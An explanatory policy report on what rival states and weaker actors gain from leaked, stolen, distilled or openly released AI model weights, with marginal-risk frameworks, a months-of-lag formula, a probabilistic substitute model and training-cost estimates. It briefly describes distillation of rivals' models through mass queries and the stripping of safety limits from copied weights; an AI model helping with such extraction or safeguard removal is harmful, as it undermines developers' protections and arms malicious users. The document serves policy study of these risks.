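# Do adversaries gain from leaked, stolen or openly released AI models?

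## What is the dispute about?

Large AI models such as GPT, Claude and Kimi consist mostly of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Training is expensive, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help or consent. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about what a hostile state or group gains from obtaining a model's weights, whether the developer published them or someone took them. One side believes that the recipient saves years of expensive work. The other believes that a capable recipient would soon have reached much the same ability without them, and that publishing weights does the developer's own country more good than harm.

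In this dispute, an adversary is a state or group hostile to the developer's country. The word usually means China for an American company, but it may mean the United States for Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes Kimi.

### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numerical dials until the system can predict text. The first stage, pretraining, builds the model's basic abilities and takes large amounts of computing power. The second, post-training, refines how the model handles particular tasks. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by the GovAI researcher Qian, cites an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026.

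Chips are a scarcer input than money. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations expects the gap between the company's major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all access to overseas data centres, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Copying a trained model is much easier than training one. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, the numbers that training produces. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. An adversary that copies a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for inference compute, the chips and power needed to run it. Moonshot itself had so little inference compute to spare that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after K3's debut.

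Having a model's weights also doesn't give someone everything the developer knows. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An open-source model should also come with code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to study and modify the system, although researchers still disagree about how much is enough. Somebody who has only the weights can run the model and fine-tune it (train it a little further on their own data, with a small fraction of the original computing), but doesn't learn how to build the next one. This matters because weights lose their value quickly as better models appear, a point that the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) makes in passing and that both sides tend to forget.

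### Four ways to an adversary

The simplest way for adversaries to get a model is through open release, in which the developer posts the weights and adversaries can download them as soon as anyone else. A licence may forbid some uses, but people can ignore it. Meta's licence for its Llama models ruled out military applications, and researchers tied to the Chinese army built on Llama anyway.

A leak makes a model's weights public against the developer's will. The effect resembles an open release, except that a leaked model still has any dangerous abilities the developer had not yet removed. This difference could be large, because a developer that plans to publish a model can weaken those abilities first. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Chinese company Tencent did this when it cut back the cyber functions of its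 Hy4 model.

Theft gives the weights to one party, usually in secret. The developer may not know about the theft, and the thief's rivals gain nothing. Theft and leaks matter most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because the leading American companies do not publish theirs.

Unlike leaks, theft and open release, distillation doesn't give the adversary a model's weights. The adversary sends the model many queries and trains its own model on the answers, so it needs a reasonably good model to start from and chips to train it with. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted distillation efforts by several Chinese developers,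 including Moonshot. Moonshot attributes the improvement in its K3 model to changes in architecture, and GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that several AI researchers doubted whether an earlier American accusation against the company was technically plausible. Anthropic sells the product that it accuses others of copying, so its account needs outside confirmation. Developers also routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's without permission.

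### Rival states and weaker actors

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating all adversaries alike. A rival state, such as China for the United States, can build near-frontier models itself, but weaker actors such as smaller states, criminal gangs and terrorist groups cannot.

An adversary's gain is what it has because of the release or theft, minus what it would have had otherwise. Policy researchers call this difference marginal risk when they apply it to harms. For a rival state, it can be expressed as the time the state saves. Qian notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by months. If so, a stolen American frontier model would give China technology it would otherwise have had roughly that much later. Those months could still matter a good deal in a fast-moving contest.

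The gain is different for a weaker actor, which had no prospect of training such a model itself. The first good open-weight model, whoever releases it, may give that actor an ability it would otherwise lack. The second adds little, because the actor already has a substitute (another model good enough for the purpose). Ding and Anderson explain that hackers like open-weight systems because they can run them locally and change the settings. Researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found that attackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, but the number of countries does not show how much worse those attacks were than what the same hackers could have managed with other tools.

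Amodei's first worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States does and use them for military superiority or repression. He thinks that whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to this danger. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. His second worry is misuse in cyber or biological attacks, for which he thinks open weights probably carry more risk than closed ones.

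### The case that adversaries gain a great deal

Put as strongly as its supporters could wish, the first position runs as follows.

1. The weights of a frontier model embody spending on chips, data and skilled people that an adversary would otherwise have to match, and that American export controls on chips exist to stop China from matching.
2. A copy costs next to nothing, and adapting it takes far less computing than the original training did.
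3. Hostile armed forces, intelligence services and criminals can use the copy for their own ends, and can strip out its safety limits first.
4. Nobody can call the copy back, whatever the developer later learns about its dangers.

It follows that publishing a frontier model, or guarding it badly, permanently gives away an advantage that was expensive to build. Together, the first two premises also support the argument that export controls on chips may hold China back less than intended if a model has already been pretrained in America and is free to download. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, raised this argument in the months after the White House's October 2023 order on AI.

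The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, took this position in a November 2024 article. It called Meta's plan to keep releasing ever stronger models "a grave mistake" that would let China jump to the state of the art overnight. But it dismissed concerns about the Chinese army's use of Llama because Chinese developers already had models about as good. On this view, a release does harm to the extent that the model is better than what the adversary already has. The foundation also forecast that the gap between the United States and China would widen as the chip controls took effect. That has not clearly happened, as observers were still describing a lag of months two years later.

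Amodei accepts the fourth premise, and accepts the third for weaker actors, but he rejects a ban on open-weight models and says Anthropic has never sought one. He wants tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic earns its money from closed models and competes with free ones, and some critics accused it of hiding a business motive behind a security argument. Amodei denies this.

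The third holder is China's Ministry of Commerce, which proposed in October 2026 to restrict exports of the country's most advanced AI model weights. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the ministry's reasons, which include the risk that non-state actors or "malicious entities" will use the technology against critical infrastructure and defence industries.

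### The case that they gain little, and openness pays

The second position also has four premises.

1. An adversary able to make serious use of a frontier model has a substitute already or will have one soon, home-built, foreign or distilled.
2. Weights are a small part of military power. An army also needs inference compute, data about its own operations, people who can fit the model into weapons and staff work, and good reason to trust the output.
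3. Openness strengthens the developer's side, because more of its firms can build on the model, more of its researchers can find the flaws, and its defenders get tools as good as the attackers'.
4. A country that withholds its models gives up these benefits and sends the world's users to a rival's.

So restriction harms the developer's country more than it harms the adversary. The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 25 companies and groups signed at its launch on 24 July and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Microsoft, which rents out computing, both profit when more people run models, whoever made them. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* said that the leading sellers of closed models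 would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google both signed later, which left Anthropic as the notable absence.

The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues the first and fourth premises most directly. Its article *Model Panic* centers on whether closing off one provider controls a capability or only decides who gets it easily and who must look elsewhere. R Street says GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, performs within one percentage point of the leading American models, but does not name the test. Qian, who relies on an index that combines many benchmarks, finds China nowhere close to catching up. Both claims can be true, since a model may match the leaders on one test and trail them in general. But the first premise requires a substitute good enough for the adversary's purpose, which neither figure was designed to measure.

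The second premise is the least supported of the four, because neither the letter nor R Street's article defends it. CSET comes closest, suggesting that armed forces and intelligence agencies may find open models too unreliable for sensitive work and prefer to commission closed ones from developers. But CSET was speculating about the models of early 2024, and it listed this among the effects whose direction it could not judge.

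To support the third premise, the signatories cite the history of open-source software, where many people examining the code found many bugs. The Foundation for American Innovation had already objected to this analogy because anyone who finds a hole in a program can propose a repair, whereas a model's weights are an enormous array of numbers that nobody can read. Amodei instead doubts that broad access always favours the defender. In biology, for example, he thinks a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute.

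The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Microsoft and its fellow signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Hardly anyone disputes that models are easy to copy or that a release is permanent. The camps disagree about how good an adversary's next-best option is, and about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model.

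### How the debate changed direction

Until 2025 the argument was mostly about American model weights. Meta had helped popularize open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and people in Washington worried about who in China might download them. Then in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Its quality surprised American observers, and other Chinese companies followed with their own open-weight models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US government commission, reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had the largest family of derived models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese labs as the global default for open weights. It adds that the leading American labs keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation.

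K3 intensified the dispute. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that its debut prompted the industry letter. The White House was reportedly considering putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to access their models. That would govern what Americans may use, which is a separate question from what adversaries gain. Amodei observed that the people likely to misuse a Chinese model are mostly not law-abiding American businesses.

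The older question of whether a country arms its adversaries by publishing has meanwhile arisen in China. President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in July 2026, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech asked for security and controllability, and that Beijing had not decided how to balance these aims. The Commerce Ministry's draft of 16 October would restrict exports of core technology for models that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage, or that have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on data the state considers sensitive. Exporters of the listed technologies must already register before they export, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). By November Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights.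 The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for exports that involve open-source AI, so it could restrict a lot or very little.

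## How is an adversary's gain measured?

An adversary's gain from a model depends on what it does with the model and what it would have done without it. Observers can try to find out the first, but nobody can observe the second, so every figure for the gain depends on a guess about the adversary's next-best option.

### Would the adversary have had it anyway?

This argument predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible English, but withheld the largest set of weights because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt the model and published their copy to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make withholding the weights futile.

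In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where a would-be attacker would acquire the knowledge even without a particular publication. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from another attacker, or wait for a different research group to publish it. The more likely these are, the less difference the original publication makes.

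Shevlane and Dafoe nevertheless want researchers to ignore the chance that another group will publish. They argue that if everyone used that chance as an excuse, everyone would publish, so a researcher should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This rule is meant for deciding whether to publish. Measuring what an adversary gained requires counting the other group's publication, because the adversary would have read it. The rule also works less well across borders. An American developer can hope that its restraint spreads to other American developers, but neither it nor the US government decides what the Chinese developer Moonshot publishes.

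An adversary also has to be able to use what it gets. The actors who gain most are therefore those who can apply the knowledge but couldn't have produced it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Which actors fall in this zone depends on what the developer discloses. A scientific insight helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since skilled ones could write it from the paper. Weights help actors who lack the money to train a model, and the benefit grows with the amount of computing the training took.

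For very large models the zone may be quite narrow. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing and expertise. But those actors are also the most likely to have a substitute already. Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, co-wrote the framework and publishes such models, so it has an interest in the framework's conclusion. The zone widens again when someone makes a smaller version, as DeepSeek did by releasing six small distilled models alongside R1.

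In the GPT-2 debate, some people doubted that publication would matter much to states running disinformation campaigns, since those states might employ researchers who could do the work themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this considers only the most capable wrongdoers. They also warn against judging a model by its weaknesses at release. One objection to withholding GPT-2 was that propagandists could not steer its text, but later research soon began to overcome this limitation.

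### The marginal-risk framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the same idea into a six-step procedure. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. They tried out the procedure on the use of AI to find security holes in software.

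1. Name the threat and the people who pose it. Here they are individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored attackers, with very different resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Hackers have long had automated tools for finding holes, some of them free, and they need only one hole where the defender must close them all.
3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations layer their protections, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
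4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. Closed models were not clearly safer, because their providers struggle to tell an attacker's search for holes from a defender's.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
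6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models won't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they called it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill produce them, could be fine-tuned on a particular person and ran on a phone. Victims had already come forward. Older tools existed in both cases, but the image models brought in many people who couldn't have used the older tools.

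The conclusion about cyber risk was a judgement about early 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but the procedure is less dated. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. Those six can't establish an added risk by themselves, though their findings may still be correct. For example, a researcher may find that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Whether this is alarming depends on step two, since much of that information is already on the internet.

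*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring added risk as the absolute increase in harm rather than the percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure covers only known threats and offers no way to weigh risks against benefits. It is also limited for the present question because it was designed for misuse, where one can ask how many more people are harmed, whereas a rival state that obtains a model mainly saves time.

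### Counting the gain in months

The following calculation is this text's own illustration and uses invented numbers. Measure every model by how many months it trails the developer's best. The rival's best model trails by L months, the best open model from anyone else trails by m, and the newly released model trails by k. Without the release, the rival would use whichever is better of its own model and the other open one, so it would trail by the smaller of L and m. With the release it trails by k, provided that is an improvement. The gain is therefore:

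max(0, min(L, m) − k) months

| Case | L | m | k | Gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state, recent model released | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Rival state, older model released | 6 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Rival state steals the best model | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Weaker actor, recent model released | 60 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Weaker actor, no other open models | 60 | none | 2 | 58 |

The older model gives the rival nothing, because the rival already has something better. The last two rows matter most for policy. An actor five years behind would gain 58 months if the released model were the only one available. If somebody else has already published a model that trails the frontier by five months, the same actor gains only three months, as much as the rival state. Other countries' open models therefore limit the gain even for actors that could never have trained such a model. Distilled copies limit it in the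 same way, because they are also substitutes.

This cap applies only to actors with the chips to run the other models. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips), whereas the larger version of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Suppose a criminal group owns one such chip, and the best existing model it can run trails the frontier by 14 months. The group would gain eight months from the release of a new small model that trails by six months, while the rival state in the table would gain nothing from it.

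The formula also covers a Chinese developer whose adversary is the United States. If the best American models are ahead of the developer's own, L is negative and the release saves the leading American laboratories no time. American companies may still save money by running the Chinese model, but the formula measures only capability.

If all the lags stay constant, a three-month gain lasts three months, after which the rival would have had an equally good model anyway. The rival benefits for longer only if it uses the model in those months for something with lasting effects, such as stealing secrets or speeding up its own research.

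A zero in the table is also less certain than it looks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list conditions under which a dangerous model adds nothing because an equally capable one is already available. Bad actors must know about the existing model and be able to switch to it easily. For example, a terrorist who has only heard of the more famous model gains from its release even if a better one was already available. Bad actors must also get no extra benefit from using the two models together, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely because different models have different strengths.

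### One release or all of them?

Measuring one release at a time can also hide a large total gain. Suppose two developers each publish a model that trails by two months, and an adversary would otherwise trail by 60. Each developer can truthfully report that its release added nothing, because the other model was available anyway, but together they've given the adversary 58 months. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who got cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all the owners liable.

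*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees value in comparing a new model with other available models instead of with the web, but warns that if each open release is approved by comparison with the last one, small increases in risk could add up. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Williams and colleagues report that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models.

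Each baseline is right for a different question. To measure what one release gave one adversary, an analyst should include in the baseline every substitute that the adversary could really have used. To measure what publishing weights in general has given adversaries, the analyst should remove all open models from the baseline, which will produce a much bigger number. R Street argues that closing off one provider mostly decides who must look elsewhere. That argument relies on the first baseline, so it can't show that open models as a whole have made little difference.

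Models that do not exist yet are harder to account for. A rival's next model is clearly relevant to how much time a release saves that rival. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies account for the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

### When the substitute's arrival is uncertain

The months formula treats lags as known. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, July 2026), a preprint that has since been revised, instead treats the time until an actor without the model gets an adequate substitute as random. Adequate means good enough for a particular purpose by a particular date, so a model might be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion. Commey assumes that the wait follows an exponential distribution with rate λ per year. This means that the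 average wait is 1/λ years, and that an actor that still lacks a substitute has the same chance of getting one next week as it had in any earlier week.

The probability that the actor has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). An immediate release that everyone can use raises this probability to one, which is an increase of e^(−λt). If the model's capability is worth q to the actor, the release adds

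q·e^(−λt)

of expected capability at time t. An actor with λ = 2 waits six months on average, and after one year the release has added only 0.135q to what it could expect to have. An actor with λ = 0.2 waits five years on average, and the release has added 0.819q.

Those average waits match the lags of six and 60 months in the earlier illustration, and other people's open models cap the gain here too. In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add. Suppose other open models reach the slow actor at a rate of 2.4 per year, an average wait of five months. The slow actor's total rate then rises from 0.2 to 2.6 per year, and its gain after a year falls from 0.819q to 0.074q.

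The gain also depends heavily on how long after the release it is measured. On the day of release, every actor without a substitute gains the full q. After three months, the fast actor's gain is still 0.607q. Two people could therefore agree on λ but disagree about whether the release matters, if one expects a crisis next month and the other is thinking about the next decade.

Commey compares sophisticated adversaries with the many scattered defenders who maintain software and protect organisations. Proposition 1 concerns how long each group has the capability if the developer restricts access. Commey adds up the expected time, giving later years less weight with a discount rate ρ, and gets λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)) for each group, where λ is the rate at which that group finds substitutes. This total rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders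 exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

With Commey's illustrative values of ρ = 0.35 and a rate of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, adversaries have the capability for 2.09 discounted years and defenders for 1.90, out of a possible 2.86. An immediate release raises both to 2.86. Subtracting gives adversaries a gain of 0.77 discounted years, which is smaller than the defenders' gain of 0.95 but not trivial.

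Proposition 2 concerns a single date. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more expected capability to the group that finds substitutes more slowly. So if adversaries find substitutes faster, defenders gain more from release at every future date. Commey states that neither proposition shows release to be the better policy, because that also depends on how much harm or protection each group produces with the capability it gains.

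### Cases that reverse the result

The result reverses when defenders are faster. In Commey's example, the rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders. After one year, release has added 0.819 to the adversaries and 0.223 to the defenders, so the adversaries have gained about 3.7 times as much. This case is plausible. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that some defenders against AI misuse are large technology companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would be more likely than attackers to discover the relevant knowledge themselves.

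Adversaries can also gain more because the model is more useful to them. In Commey's example, adversaries get substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at a rate of 0.5, so release would help defenders more if the capability were worth the same to both. But if it is worth five times as much to adversaries, release adds 0.677 to them after a year and 0.607 to defenders. Anyone using Proposition 2 to argue for openness therefore has to show that attackers don't get much more out of the same model, as well as who has substitutes.

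The third problem for the optimistic reading is opportunistic attackers, who would use a capable model if it were easy to get but would never steal or distil one. Commey sets their rate near zero, so release gives them almost the full value of the model. This only makes sense if no comparable model is free to download. Once one is, opportunists can get it as easily as anybody else, and their rate is no longer near zero. Commey's model then agrees with the table above, where most of the gain comes from the first good open release.

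### How much do the assumptions matter?

Commey treats an actor as having either an adequate substitute or none, but real substitutes are often partly adequate. If a hacker's current model finds half the flaws a new one would, the hacker gains something from the new one, but less than q. The months formula handles this better because it grades models by their lag, but it assumes that a month of progress is worth the same at any point and for any purpose.

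The constant rate is unrealistic for a rival state with a training schedule. Suppose the rival is certain to finish an equivalent model in exactly six months. A release then adds the full q until that day and nothing afterwards. The exponential version with the same average wait gives 0.435q after five months and 0.135q after a year. Ignoring discounting, both versions add up to half a year of q, so the assumption makes little difference to the total advantage but a large difference to the advantage in a particular month.

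I would worry more about the assumption that routes are independent.

A weaker actor might hope to use a Chinese open model, distil an American one or buy a distilled copy, but these options may not be independent. Tighter chip controls could slow several Chinese developers at once, and China's proposed export rules could close off several sources of open weights together. If so, adding up the rates at which substitutes arrive overstates the chance of getting one, and the estimated gain comes out too low. Adversaries' and defenders' waiting times aren't independent either, because both groups can download a foreign open model on the same day.

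The basic formula also assumes that everyone can use a released model immediately. Commey has a version that includes a delay between release and effective use. In that version, an actor gains nothing if setting up the released model takes longer than finding a substitute. A model as large as K3 could easily involve such a delay.

Finally, Commey chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanisms and did not estimate them from data. The preprint lists six quantities that nobody has measured, starting with the time sophisticated actors need to get an adequate substitute by any route. Published lags don't measure that time. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but this compares release dates, not how long a given actor takes to get a working system. The figures of 0.135q and 0.819q show how much the result depends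 on λ and are not estimates for China or for a criminal group.

### Absolute and relative gains

An adversary's absolute gain is the increase in what it can do. Its relative gain is that increase minus whatever the developer's side gains from the same event. In a theft the two are usually equal, because the developer already had the model and its country gets nothing new. After an open release, the absolute gain can be positive while the relative gain is negative. For example, with rates of 2 for the adversary and 0.5 for the developer's own defenders, and equal usefulness, release adds 0.135q to the adversary after a year and 0.607q to the defenders, so the adversary's relative gain is −0.471q.

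Whether relative or absolute gain matters more depends on the threat. In a military contest between rival states, relative gain mostly matters. If a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen, the absolute gain matters more, because better hospital software in the developer's country from the same release does little to offset the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe give a case in which the relative gain is roughly zero and the absolute gains are still dangerous. If someone had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would both have become more able to destroy each other's cities, and neither could have used the knowledge to build better bunkers. They add that such weapons may deter attacks, since each side can retaliate.

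Commey uses the term "capability moat" for the difference between what privileged and poorly resourced actors can do, and notes that releasing a model can narrow the moat while increasing the total capability for harm. He compares this to cheap drones in Ukraine, which first helped the weaker side against a larger and better-equipped army. That advantage shrank once both sides had drones, and both then had to pay for expensive defences.

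## What would it cost a rival to build the same model?

Getting a developer's weights would save a rival state roughly the money, chips and time it would need to build a comparable model itself. The cost of building one includes the final training run, the experiments and failed runs before it, data, staff and chips. In public arguments about how cheaply China builds models, people often mistake the cost of the final run for the total cost.

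### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million paid for

The best-known cost figure is for V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, a month before R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the training as 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at a cost of $5.576 million, or $2 per chip-hour.

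The figure is plausible for what it measures. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s at once and needed about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so pretraining took a little under eight weeks. Meta had used 30.8 million chip-hours on its largest Llama 3 model, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

DeepSeek said the sum excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to see how much it matters. *How DeepSeek Did It* reports that sceptics also pointed to salaries, failed runs, and the cost of acquiring and labelling data. A price of $2 an hour also assumes that somebody has already bought the chips and installed them in a working data centre.

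Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* tries to estimate the rest. Its author, who helps build open models at the American institute Ai2, thinks the pretraining experiments probably took two to four times as much computing as DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, that adds about $11 million to $22 million. DeepSeek's technical report lists 139 technical authors, and outside estimates put its fleet at the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Interconnects concludes that a year of DeepSeek's operations costs closer to $500 million. This is an outsider's rough guess, and a year of operations pays for more than one model, so the cost of V3 lies somewhere between $5.576 million and $500 million.

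Developers need so many runs because they can't predict from theory which settings will work. For one post-training project, Ai2 fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it settled on a recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later model with 32 billion weights, puts the cost of training at $2.75 million. To choose the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) for one stage of post-training, the team tried four values in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. This used about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000. In another stage, a similar search should have taken about 18 hours but took days because the cluster kept failing. The $2.75 million is mostly the cost of applying a recipe that the team had already worked out.

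### Experiments take most of the computing

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies for which both totals and details were available. OpenAI's total came from earlier estimates, and those of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu came from their Hong Kong listing documents. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Developer and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
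|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Denain and Wu estimated the shares by working out how many calculations each released model needed, then converting them into dollars using assumed ranges for chip prices and for how fully the developer used its chips. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's family of video models, the share falls to 12.2%. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the money.

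Staff cost less than research computing at the two Chinese companies, according to a breakdown of their total expenses by Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Denain and Wu's analysis. Staff made up 15% of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23% of Zhipu's in the first half of that year, while research computing made up 45% and 59%. The breakdown doesn't list data separately, so it doesn't show what a rival would have to pay for text, expert answers or labelling.

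A rival that had to repeat all of OpenAI's experiments would pay about ten times the price of the final run. But if most of that money goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer from somebody else can avoid much of the cost. Companies that can copy the leaders should then need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax fits it, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially since leaving out a single family of models nearly halves one of the shares.

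### Can a rival copy the ideas instead?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether more efficient methods can make up for such a gap. It points out that a more efficient method helps a poorer developer catch up only if it helps that developer more than the richer one. If both use the method and benefit equally, the tenfold gap doesn't shrink.

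The best example of fast copying is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which academics came close to reproducing within seven months. They knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Their version scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half the computing. Similarly, after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used a tenth as much computing as o1, though it calls its o1 figure speculative.

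Epoch still judges copying ideas too weak to close a tenfold gap. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would improve in the meantime. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers around $350,000 a year, while DeepSeek pays $100,000 to $200,000. Some methods also save more computing at larger scales, so they help richer developers most. Epoch thinks distillation helps followers more than copying ideas does, but probably not enough to close the whole gap. It acknowledges that its evidence for all this is limited.

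That judgement is about whether followers can catch up with leaders who keep improving their models. Matching one particular model is much easier, and the value of stolen weights depends on how soon a rival could do that. A rival that never catches up could still reproduce each American model within a year of its release.

How soon a rival could build the same model depends on chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia that cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,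 the largest AI data centre in the world.

Money won't quickly fix China's chip shortage, because Huawei can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Together, these forecasts imply that the total computing power of Nvidia's output would still be about 100 times Huawei's in 2028, down from about 200 times in 2026. Chinese developers also have other sources of computing power, including overseas data centres and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia.

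### How far behind are the followers?

Several organisations have tried to measure the lag directly. They usually find the first leading model that performed as well as the follower's newest one, then count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one scale. The index gives each model an ability θ, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a. It expects the model to score

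1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

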